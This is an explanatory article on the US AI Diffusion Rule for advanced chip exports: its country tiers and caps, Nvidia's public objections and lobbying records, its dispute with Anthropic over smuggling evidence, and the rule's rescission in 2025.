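# Nvidia's lobbying against the AI Diffusion Rule, and the rule's rescission

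## What the AI Diffusion Rule required

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US regulation on the export of advanced AI chips. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last full week in office, as the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The rule would have required a US licence to export these chips to any country and would have capped the computing power that most countries could buy. Nvidia, the largest supplier of the chips, publicly objected to the rule and lobbied against it. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. A new regulation formally removed most of it in November 2026.

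Nvidia, a California company, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. Developers use them in data centres to train and run AI models. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, treated Nvidia's H100 chip as the industry standard for AI work. Common estimates gave Nvidia 80 per cent or more of the AI chip market in January 2025, so a limit on how many advanced chips the world could buy largely restricted Nvidia's sales.

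The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. Under the act, Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and may require a licence to export them, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country. BIS reviews some applications with a presumption of approval and others with a presumption of denial. A licence exception allows a shipment without an individual licence if the exporter and the buyer meet set conditions.

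### Earlier controls and the reasons for a new rule

BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions in October 2023. Under the tighter restrictions, exporters have needed a licence since 17 November 2023 to supply the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Exporters also needed licences to sell to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, but not to much of the rest of the world.

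That left two ways round the controls. A buyer in a third country could divert legally exported chips to China. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, warned that smugglers were supplying China with advanced chips despite the restrictions. A Chinese company could also lease computing power in a data centre abroad without importing any chips. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) described the new rule as an attempt to keep China from getting US technology through third countries.

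In the preamble to the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS argued that more capable AI models would support powerful cyberattacks, assist mass surveillance and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. It also expected the same models to bring large economic and social benefits in the hands of vetted users. The White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), added the commercial and strategic aim of keeping the most advanced training at home while ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails". So the administration wanted American chips to spread, but only in quantities and places it could supervise. CSIS interpreted the objective as keeping the middle group of countries at least a generation behind the frontier of AI, a harsher description than any in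 the fact sheet.

### The worldwide licence and the three groups of countries

The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,824. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the threshold for control as 4,800 TPP, or 1,600 TPP for chips with enough performance per unit of area. The H100's TPP is more than three times the first threshold.

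The rule required a licence to send chips above the threshold, or computers containing them, "to or within any destination worldwide", according to the archive copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). One exception, which did not apply to embargoed countries, covered chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres, which would include those in powerful gaming cards. Another let private companies receive chips for development, manufacture and storage, so that production could continue across borders.

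How the licence requirement applied depended on where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. The usual shorthand for this system is "three tiers".

- **Close allies.** The rule listed 18 partners alongside the United States. Twelve were in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland) and five in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand). The other was Canada. Companies both located and headquartered in these countries could buy without a licence and without a cap.
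- **Embargoed countries.** This group consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial, and the same applied to their companies' subsidiaries anywhere else.
- **All other countries.** Exporters could obtain licences, but only up to a national cap on computing power. India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland all fell here.

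The White House said that "no restrictions" applied to sales to the 18 allies, which was nearly true. Buyers in those countries still had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the allied group without permission, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The exporter had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or roughly 16,000 H100s.

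### The caps, converted into chips

BIS set all its quantity limits in TPP. At 15,824 TPP for each H100, and counting whole chips only, they convert as follows.

| Limit | TPP | H100 chips |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,699 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,924 |
| Country cap, doubled by agreement | 1,580,000,000 | 99,848 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,006 |
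| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,017 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,020 |

These match the White House's rounded figures of 1,700, 50,000, 100,000 and 320,000 chips. CSIS calculated a country cap of 49,901 chips, apparently because it rated the H100 slightly higher.

The country cap was a three-year total, and chips exported before 2025 did not count towards it. CSIS estimated that the 50,000 H100s it allowed would cost roughly $1.25 billion, so the cap was not small by the standards of most national markets. But it was set in computing power, so it allowed fewer chips of each new, more powerful generation. By CSIS's conversion, it was equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 13,200 of the later GB300s. The low-volume limit was equivalent to fewer than 500 GB300s.

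### The routes open to a Polish buyer

Poland was not among the 18 allies, although it is a NATO member and a close partner of the United States. CSIS suggested that Washington had left eastern European countries off the list because it saw them as diversion risks. A data centre operator based in Warsaw would have had the same choices as an Indian company.

If the operator needed only a few chips, it could use the low-volume exception. Under BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), it could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year from all suppliers combined, after certifying that it had not used up its allowance. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so the operator could not get more by setting up subsidiaries. Purchases through distributors did not qualify, according to the government's filing notice, *New BIS License Type C75*. The notice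 describes the permitted quantities as well below what is needed to train the most advanced models. Chips received under the exception did not count against Poland's cap.

For a larger order, the operator's supplier would apply for a licence and attach the purchase order. BIS would presume approval as long as Poland remained under 790 million TPP. Above that cap, it would apply a policy of denial, whatever the buyer's merits. One big project could in principle use up most of the country's allowance and leave later applicants with nothing. The Polish government could raise the cap by up to 100 per cent by giving Washington assurances, which the White House described as covering export controls, clean energy and technology security.

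The most generous route was to become a national validated end user, a data centre operator that BIS has approved in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirmed that the operator would then have its own allowance in Poland, separate from the national cap. This allowance started at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in the first quarter of 2025 and rose in steps to the 320,000 chips in the table. The steps were cumulative, so the final figure was the most the company could have installed in the country, including earlier purchases. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the Emirati technology company G42 as an example of a business that could gain far higher limits in this way.

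The application would have required our Warsaw operator to list its current and potential customers, disclose ties to Chinese companies, and explain how it could verify that the chips had stayed in Poland, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. It is unclear whether the operator would also have needed its government's help. Under one provision in AGORA's copy of the rule, the United States "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting the status. Another provision makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition for applicants from the middle group. CSIS described such assurances as strongly encouraged.

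Finally, the operator's customers could rent computing power in Poland from a foreign cloud company, which could qualify as the rule's other type of validated end user.

### Universal validated end users

Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply to be universal validated end users. A single approval let them build data centres in any country outside the embargoed group, without drawing on the host country's cap. In return they accepted limits on where they placed their computing power:

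- no more than 25 per cent of their total outside the allied countries and the United States;
- no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group;
- for US companies, no more than 50 per cent outside the United States.

An American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s could thus have placed 70,000 of them in Poland, more than Poland's entire cap for other buyers. It would have had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a data centre in a new location.

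The industry as a whole was already not far from these percentages. CSIS cited data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that the United States had over half of AI data centre capacity, and that the United States and the 18 allies together had more than three quarters. Individual companies could still exceed the limits. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably take it over 7 per cent.

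### Model weights and rented computing power

The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model without needing the chips to train it. CSIS gives the threshold as 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the level it associated with GPT-4 and other leading models of the time. Exporters needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, with a presumption of denial for recipients headquartered outside the United States and the 18 allies. Companies from these countries could use an exception, and could store weights in a middle-group country if the facility met the security conditions.

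The rule exempted weights that a developer had published openly. It also exempted a closed model if its training took less computing than it would take to match the best openly published model, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. The control extended to weights produced abroad if the developer had trained the model on American-controlled chips.

The rule only partly restricted the renting of chips. It warned cloud providers that helping a customer from outside the allied group to train a model above the threshold was a "red flag". The provider should then ask whether the customer intended to export the weights and, if so, apply for a licence. Validated end users needed permission from BIS to do such training for those customers. They could still rent out chips for running models, and could fine-tune an advanced model if this took no more than a quarter of the computing used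 in its original training.

### Security conditions

Validated end users of both types had to follow 19 numbered guidelines. Some dealt with Chinese influence. A company had to be free of ties to the militaries and intelligence services of embargoed countries, and to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from China. Twice a year, it had to tell BIS how many chips it had at each facility.

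Data centres also had to meet the US government's "FedRAMP High" standard for cloud security, and an outside assessor had to certify this each year. The areas housing the servers could not have windows. Operators needed either a guard patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, and they had to vet everyone with unescorted access. Advanced model weights had to be kept on dedicated machines, with limits on how fast data could leave them, to make it harder for an intruder or a user to extract a model.

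### Dates

BIS published the text on 15 January 2025 as an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect at once, with public comment afterwards. It legally took effect on 13 January, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, which was also the deadline for comments. Validated end users had until 15 January 2026 to meet the guidelines on data centre security, AI cybersecurity and staff vetting. Companies could use the new exceptions immediately.

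Only days before the May deadline, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule's text is good evidence of what exporters and buyers would have had to do, and of how many chips the caps would have allowed. It doesn't show how many chips the rule would have kept from China or how many sales Nvidia would have lost, and CSIS's expectations for Malaysia and Oracle remain forecasts. BIS did begin counting licensed chips against the country caps from 13 January 2025, and set up a public dashboard to track the count, which it last updated on 10 February.

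## Nvidia's public case against the rule

On 13 January 2025, the day the White House announced the AI Diffusion Rule, Nvidia published a response by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, on its blog. *NVIDIA Statement on the Biden Administration's Misguided 'AI Diffusion' Rule* is the fullest account of the company's objections from the months before the rule's compliance date.

### Finkle's argument

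Finkle began by writing that the federal government had for decades wisely let companies design, market and sell mainstream computers and software as they chose. The first Trump administration, he argued, had laid the foundation for American success in AI by letting industry "compete and win on merit without compromising national security". Companies, universities and start-ups around the world had adopted AI built on American technology, bringing growth at home and abroad.

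He argued that the Biden administration was putting that progress at risk with a "200+ page regulatory morass" that would give officials control over how American companies designed and marketed their chips, computers and software. He accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes and stifle competition". The rule, he said, would not make the country safer, because it covered technology already common in consumer hardware, and it would weaken American companies against foreign competitors. He also said it was already harming US interests, although exporters had 120 days before they had to comply. He ended the post, published a week before Donald Trump took office, by looking forward to "a return to policies that strengthen American leadership".

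In another statement, which HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions* printed in full, Finkle asked President Biden not to "preempt incoming President Trump". He called the country cap extreme and predicted that it would push the world towards "alternative technologies". He also described AI as ubiquitous and essential, like electricity.

The tone was new for Nvidia. According to Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*, the company had usually left policy arguments to trade associations and had been cautious during the 2024 election campaign. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions* offered what it called the cynical interpretation, that Nvidia was flattering Trump in the hope that he would repeal the rule. HotHardware pointed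 out that Trump had himself restricted technology exports to China in his first term, which Nvidia's praise left out.

Finkle's statements are good evidence of Nvidia's position and the reasons it gave publicly. They don't show whether his forecasts were right or whether anyone in the new administration acted on what he said. His specific charges are easier to check.

### "Drafted in secret and without proper legislative review"

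The second half of Finkle's charge has little legal basis. Congress had already delegated the power to control exports, so lawmakers did not have to vote on the rule. BIS cited section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts export rules from the usual US rulemaking requirements of advance notice, public participation and a delay before taking effect. BIS had also used an interim final rule for its October 2022 restrictions on China.

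His complaint about secrecy was stronger. In the preamble, BIS described a year of work with the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the intelligence agencies, but mentioned no public consultation on a draft. The law allowed such a consultation but didn't require it.

Companies could respond to the rule once its text went on public display on 10 January, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited the public to an online briefing on 15 January (BIS, 2025). The docket received 67 comments (Federal Register, 2025). But the comment period ran until the compliance date of 15 May. Unless BIS postponed that date or acted on comments as they arrived, companies would have had to follow the original text while officials were still considering objections to it.

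### Gaming PCs and "mainstream" computers

Finkle wrote that the rule would control "technology that is already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". This was true of a few products, based on the performance threshold alone. PC Gamer expected the rule to affect two of Nvidia's gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and the new RTX 5090, but nothing less powerful.

Even these two could qualify for an exception to the licence requirement, called Advanced Computing Authorized, which covered chips not made or marketed for data centres. Until January 2025 the exception applied only to certain groups of countries, but when BIS made the licence requirement worldwide, it extended the exception to match. A shop in Warsaw could therefore have kept importing RTX 5090s without a licence, and the cards would not have counted against Poland's cap, because BIS counted only chips it had licensed.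 For buyers in China, a related exception required the exporter to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping.

So the charge was misleading about gaming cards, but stronger if Finkle meant that data centres use the same underlying technology for ordinary work. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) pointed out that advanced chips also analyse large data sets, generate graphics and solve optimisation problems, often without any AI. The rule's caps applied to data centre chips whatever the buyer used them for.

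His complaint about control over design and marketing was exaggerated, since BIS did not tell Nvidia how to design a chip, but it had some basis. The exception depended on whether a company had designed or marketed a product for data centres, so two equally powerful chips could face different rules because of how Nvidia marketed them.

### "Do nothing to enhance U.S. security"

This was Finkle's most important claim, because BIS had justified the rule largely by the risk of diversion. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed.

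By then, CNAS (2023) had forecast that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried, and journalists had found an active market. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that there were more than 70 distributors, 25 of which it had contacted, and the New York Times reported in August that nearly 100 shops claimed to sell the chips. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time.

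CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) tried to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 by modelling two routes. In the first, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the second, smugglers set up working cloud companies, buy large numbers of chips directly from server builders, and send some of them on to China. The report assigned a range of plausible values to each uncertain quantity, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, and ran the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. It describes the result as a distribution of possible outcomes, not a count of confirmed cases.

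As a rough check, researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. First, it compiled allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and adjusted the total for false claims and undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of the trade. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle. It then combined the two results, giving more weight to the first.

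| Estimate | Year covered | Median, chips | Range, chips |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

Epoch AI estimated the computing power smuggled over both years together at 660,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly a third of China's total, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. CNAS's median for 2024 would have made up about 10 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year. The two medians are close, but they are not independent, because Epoch AI based part of its resale model on CNAS's. About nine tenths of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's list comes from two large cases that became public well after Finkle wrote.

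Diversion was therefore a real and probably large problem by the time Nvidia dismissed the rule, but that doesn't show how much of it the rule would have stopped. A cloud company acting as a front in Malaysia or Singapore, both in the middle group, would have needed a licence or validated status for a large order, and BIS could have asked about its customers. A shell company buying from a reseller would also have needed a licence, since the low-volume exception excluded sales through distributors. But if it bought directly from an exporter and hid its true ownership, it could have received up to 1,699 H100s a year with no prior review. That limit would have allowed the orders of 200 or 300 chips that one seller described to the Times, but not an order of 2,000 H100s like the one another seller described.

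The rule's effect would also have depended heavily on enforcement. A licence requirement deters a front company only if somebody checks where the chips went, and CNAS calculated that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double what BIS spent on export enforcement in a year. Nvidia's "nothing" was much too strong, though it would be fair to doubt that BIS could have policed the rule well.

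### Lost sales and foreign competitors

Finkle predicted that the rule would "squander America's hard-won technological advantage". Neither he nor BIS gave an estimate of lost sales. In the rule's section on regulatory costs, BIS estimated the extra paperwork at 800 submissions.

Brookings explained how the rule could cause the harm that Finkle had only asserted. It argued that the caps would create a shortage of American chips in about 150 countries. US companies would lose foreign sales, which help pay for investment at home, and would have less money to develop the next generation of chips. Countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates would look for suppliers outside US jurisdiction and form closer technology ties with China. Brookings also warned that the few companies with universal validated status would gain privileged access and lobby to keep it. This gives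 some support to Finkle's charge that the rule would rig the market.

The commentary did not put a number on the losses, and it overstated one of the limits. The 25 per cent ceiling for universal validated end users applied to where a data centre operator installed its own computing power, but the commentary treated it as a limit on what American companies could ship to the middle group. Nvidia could have sold more than 25 per cent of its chips to that group, under the country caps and to national validated end users. The commentary did not discuss the country caps or the low-volume exception.

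The country caps alone, multiplied by 150 countries, come to about 7.5 million H100s over three years, or over $187 billion of chips at CSIS's estimate of $1.25 billion per country. Most of those countries would never have used their full allowance, so the total does not indicate likely sales. But it suggests that the losses would have been concentrated in the few places planning very large data centres, such as the Gulf states, India and Malaysia. Even there, a local operator with national validated status could have obtained 320,000 H100s by 2027. BIS said it had set these allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

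If Nvidia was already selling every chip it could make, the caps would have changed where its chips went more than how many it sold, because a chip that it could not send to India would have gone to a buyer in Texas. The AI developer Anthropic relied on this argument in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it sent to BIS on 29 April. It expected demand for advanced chips to exceed supply for years, and said that the industry could not build enough data centres for both the United States and other countries in the near term. Anthropic had its own interest in this, because it competes with Chinese developers and needs large amounts of computing power in the United States.

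The forecast about Chinese suppliers depended on how soon they could offer a substitute. Anthropic found that Huawei's Ascend 910C did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. It also cited a CSIS finding that only 20 per cent of Huawei's earlier 910B chips were produced without defects, a rate that had not improved since 2020. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. A country that reached its cap in 2025 would therefore have had trouble replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's.

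The answer could be different over ten years. A government that expects Washington to ration its chips has a reason to buy an alternative, even a worse one, and its orders would help the supplier improve. BIS had fixed the caps only until 2027 and planned to review them every year, so a buyer planning a data centre for 2030 could not have known what it would be allowed to buy. This is the most plausible version of Nvidia's argument, but neither Finkle nor Brookings offered evidence of how large the effect would be.

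### What Nvidia told investors, and what Huang said

Nvidia also described the rule in a Form 8-K, which US listed companies use to report major events to investors. Securities law makes companies word these filings more carefully than political statements. Tom's Hardware's *US AI Diffusion Policy may harm Nvidia's sales* reported that the filing named eleven chips or cards that the rule would affect (the A100, A800, H100, H200, H800, B100, B200, GB200, L4, L40S and RTX 6000 Ada), along with the DGX, HGX and MGX systems.

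These products are all for data centres except the RTX 6000 Ada, a professional workstation card, and none is a gaming card. Finkle's post emphasised gaming PCs and everyday computing, but investors learned that the rule covered the core of Nvidia's AI business. The list does support his complaint about the rule's breadth, because it ranges from the most powerful systems to the L4, a small card for running models.

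Nvidia earned more from foreign sales than domestic ones, and 17 per cent of its revenue came from China, Fortune (2025) reported. The rule barely changed the controls on China, so the new risk was to sales in other foreign markets. Nvidia did estimate the cost of a different restriction. It expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion when the Trump administration limited exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, in April 2025, according to a Reuters report that CNAS cited.

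Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was more diplomatic than Finkle. According to Goldman, when an interviewer asked him in December 2024 about new controls on chip-making equipment, he replied that "interactions with the administration have been great", and the audience laughed. In January he said he would be delighted to be invited to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida resort. By about early May he was praising Chinese technology, according to Maginative's *NVIDIA and Anthropic Clash Over AI Chip Export Controls*. This matched the company's warning that China could replace American suppliers, although Anthropic's figures on Huawei were evidence against it.

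### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had supported the rule since at least March 2025, when it asked the Trump administration to lower the limit for purchases without a licence, as Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) reported. On 30 April it published a summary of its comment to BIS, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). It made three requests:

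- to let middle-group countries with secure data centres buy more chips, if their governments signed agreements against smuggling;
- to lower the low-volume limit of about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million;
- to give BIS more money for enforcement.

Anthropic also asked the administration not to pause the rule while considering changes. Finkle had cited the first Trump administration as a precedent for leaving industry alone, but Anthropic cited it as a precedent for restricting chip exports to China.

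Anthropic argued that smuggling was a serious threat, citing documented cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars and saying that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed GPUs "alongside live lobsters". The next day, an Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that American companies should "focus on innovation and rise to the challenge" instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in these ways. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning 'Tall Tales' About Chip Restrictions* carried the statement.

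Anthropic took both stories from the technology press, and The National's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip export debate* (2025) traced them. In 2023, Hong Kong authorities reportedly stopped people trying to smuggle 70 graphics cards in a cargo of live lobsters. In the other case, a woman wore a false belly to carry about 200 processors through customs.

Nvidia had reason, however, to object to these cases as evidence for the rule. The source in Anthropic's own footnote shows that the woman was carrying Intel Alder Lake chips, which are processors for ordinary PCs. The lobster shipment contained Nvidia GPUs, but 70 cards would make only a small AI data centre. Nvidia's description of its products as large and heavy was accurate for the systems that matter most, since a rack of AI servers is too big to hide under a coat.

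The rest of Anthropic's evidence was mixed. Anthropic cited an operation that sent 53,000 banned chips to China through a South Korean company for $12 million, or about $226 per chip, far below the price of any advanced AI chip. The Singapore case was much more relevant. Prosecutors there had charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million, and CNAS described the case as suspected diversion of AI servers. Anthropic wrote that prosecutors alleged a scheme to supply the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but the Reuters headline that CNAS cited attributed the link with Nvidia chips to media reports.

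Anthropic's warning that people could avoid scrutiny by making repeated purchases just under the low-volume limit also needs correcting. The limit was a yearly total, so one company could not have done this legally, but several shell companies with concealed owners could have. Anthropic based its warning about stockpiling before 15 May on earlier episodes, such as Chinese companies' $16 billion of orders for H20 chips before the April restriction. Those were direct purchases, not purchases through the third countries that the rule would have restricted.

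Nvidia's reply to CNBC addressed the two odd stories but not the larger cases or the shell companies that Anthropic's proposals depended on. In the statement, Nvidia rejected Anthropic's account of smuggling but did not give its own estimate of how many chips were reaching China.

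## Lobbying records and the decision of May 2025

Nvidia also lobbied the government directly. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies that lobby in Washington to file a report every three months, and Ned Finkle, who wrote the blog post against the rule, signed Nvidia's report for the first quarter of 2025. NVIDIA's *Lobbying Report* (2025) lists export controls among the company's issues and names "Interim Final Rule (IFR) 00636", which is the AI Diffusion Rule, Federal Register document number 2025-00636. Nvidia had lobbied both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury Departments, the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the White House science office.

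Nvidia lobbied officials on the rule in the months before they dropped it. The report names two lobbyists, Finkle and Stewart Barber. Barber had worked for the US Trade Representative and then in the White House during Trump's first term.

### Spending by quarter

Nvidia spent little on lobbying before 2025. In the first quarter of 2024, it paid $80,000 to each of two outside firms, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. The later figures come from Nvidia's own reports, as cited by the financial data company Quiver Quantitative, Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), NVIDIA (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

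| Quarter | Reported spending |
|---|---:|
| Q1 2024 | $160,000 |
| Q1 2025 | $940,000 |
| Q2 2025 | $620,000 |
| Q3 2025 | $1,900,000 |
| Q4 2025 | $1,440,000 |
| Q1 2026 | $1,290,000 |
| Q2 2026 | $1,250,000 |

Nvidia's lobbying spending for the four quarters of 2025 adds up to $4.9 million, which *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* described as seven times the total for 2024, implying about $700,000 for that year. For the third quarter of 2026, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group POGO, gave only a combined figure of about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

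Part of the jump between 2024 and 2025 may come from a change in reporting. The 2024 figures cover payments to outside firms. The federal database lists Nvidia as its own lobbying client with an effective date of 31 March 2025, which suggests that the company began reporting its own staff's lobbying only that quarter.

The timing of Nvidia's spending doesn't fit a simple story that money bought the decision. Its spending fell by a third in the second quarter of 2025, when the administration dropped the rule, and tripled the next quarter. Anthropic, which wanted to keep the rule, outspent Nvidia in the second quarter. It spent $910,000, according to Axios' *Meta tops big tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025), though the comparison is rough because more than half of the quarter came after the announcement. Axios observed in the same article that Nvidia was winning in Washington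 while spending less than other technology giants.

By then Nvidia was lobbying on other measures. Its lobbying report for the fourth quarter of 2025, as Quiver Quantitative reproduced it, listed export regulations in general and the Chip Security Act, a bill to make chip exporters verify where their products are. The report for early 2026 added two more bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act. Neither report names the AI Diffusion Rule.

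### What the filings leave out

A lobbying report gives a single total for all issues. Nvidia's $940,000 also covered energy, workforce policy, chip design and defence, so nobody outside the company can tell how much was spent on the AI Diffusion Rule. Lobbyists also don't have to disclose on the form which officials they met, when they met them, or what they asked for.

The report also leaves out some people who speak to officials for the company. The law generally counts an employee as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time for the company, so a chief executive can meet the president without appearing in the report. Nvidia's list includes neither Jensen Huang, its chief executive, nor Tim Teter, its general counsel, although sources told CBS News that Teter spoke to government officials several times a day, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.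 The news outlet NOTUS calls quarterly lobbying totals an undercount.

Outside lobbying firms file separately, so spending totals can differ greatly depending on whether their filings are counted. POGO's figures imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, while the amounts in The Next Web's article add up to $4.4 million. The difference is probably money paid to outside firms.

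CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that Teter had helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group on whose board he has long sat, as part of a campaign costing nearly $10.5 million. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not find $3.7 million of that sum in the disclosures. She also put Nvidia's own spending for 2025 at $4.97 million, $70,000 more than the total of the quarterly figures above, perhaps because the company amended a report. The campaign CBS described was about sales to China, so it is evidence of how Nvidia lobbies in Washington but not of what it did about the AI Diffusion Rule.

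### Huang's meetings, January to May 2025

Huang met Trump at the White House on 31 January. Nvidia said they discussed semiconductors and AI policy. Reuters, citing a source, reported that they talked about chip exports and DeepSeek, whose new model had just caused Nvidia's market value to fall by almost $600 billion in a day. Neither account mentions the rule by name. The discussion of chip exports could easily have included the rule, the H20 (Nvidia's chip for China, which officials were already considering restricting), or both.

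In early April Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago that cost guests $1 million each. Press reports connected the dinner with the H20, not with the rule. If Huang argued for the H20 there, he failed, because within days the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip to China.

Huang returned to the White House on 30 April for an event about investment in the United States. Of his visits, this one has the closest link to the rule, because on the same day he told reporters in Washington that the administration should change it, saying the world had changed since the Biden administration wrote it. There is no record of whether he repeated this to Trump. On 1 May he met members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee behind closed doors, reportedly to discuss Huawei's progress in AI chips. That subject is closely related to Nvidia's argument that export limits help Huawei,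 but it isn't evidence that they discussed the rule.

Huang also joined Trump in Riyadh on 13 May. A Commerce spokesperson had confirmed six days earlier that the department would replace the rule, so nothing said in Riyadh can explain the decision.

Nvidia's quarterly lobbying form is better direct evidence than the accounts of Huang's meetings, because it shows that the company's staff raised the rule with the government. The accounts show only that Huang had the opportunity to raise it.

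### Who else wanted the rule changed

Before the rule was released, Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck wrote in early January that it would be among the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. Oracle had an interest in protecting its planned data centres in Malaysia. The Semiconductor Industry Association urged the Biden administration to leave the matter to its successor and complained that industry had not had a proper say. The association was not entirely independent of Nvidia, a charter member, but it also represented Nvidia's competitors.

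Microsoft asked for a narrower change. In February its president, Brad Smith, proposed removing the quantity limits for the middle group of countries while keeping the security requirements for data centres. He warned that those countries would otherwise turn to China for AI infrastructure. Microsoft's opposition to the caps is more significant because the company was well placed to become a universal validated end user, and so had less to fear from the rule than a chip supplier did.

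Seven Republican senators wrote to Lutnick in April asking him to withdraw the rule. Like Nvidia, they argued that the limits would drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. Nvidia's lobbying may have prompted the letter, since the company had lobbied the Senate on the rule that winter, but the letter may also have come from Oracle's lobbying or the senators' own opinions.

Foreign governments objected for different reasons. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of close allies. On the day the White House announced the rule, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the whole Union should be able to buy American chips without limits. Poland's digital affairs minister also protested. The United Arab Emirates, also in the middle group, had more to offer. After its national security adviser visited Washington in March, the White House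 announced an Emirati commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

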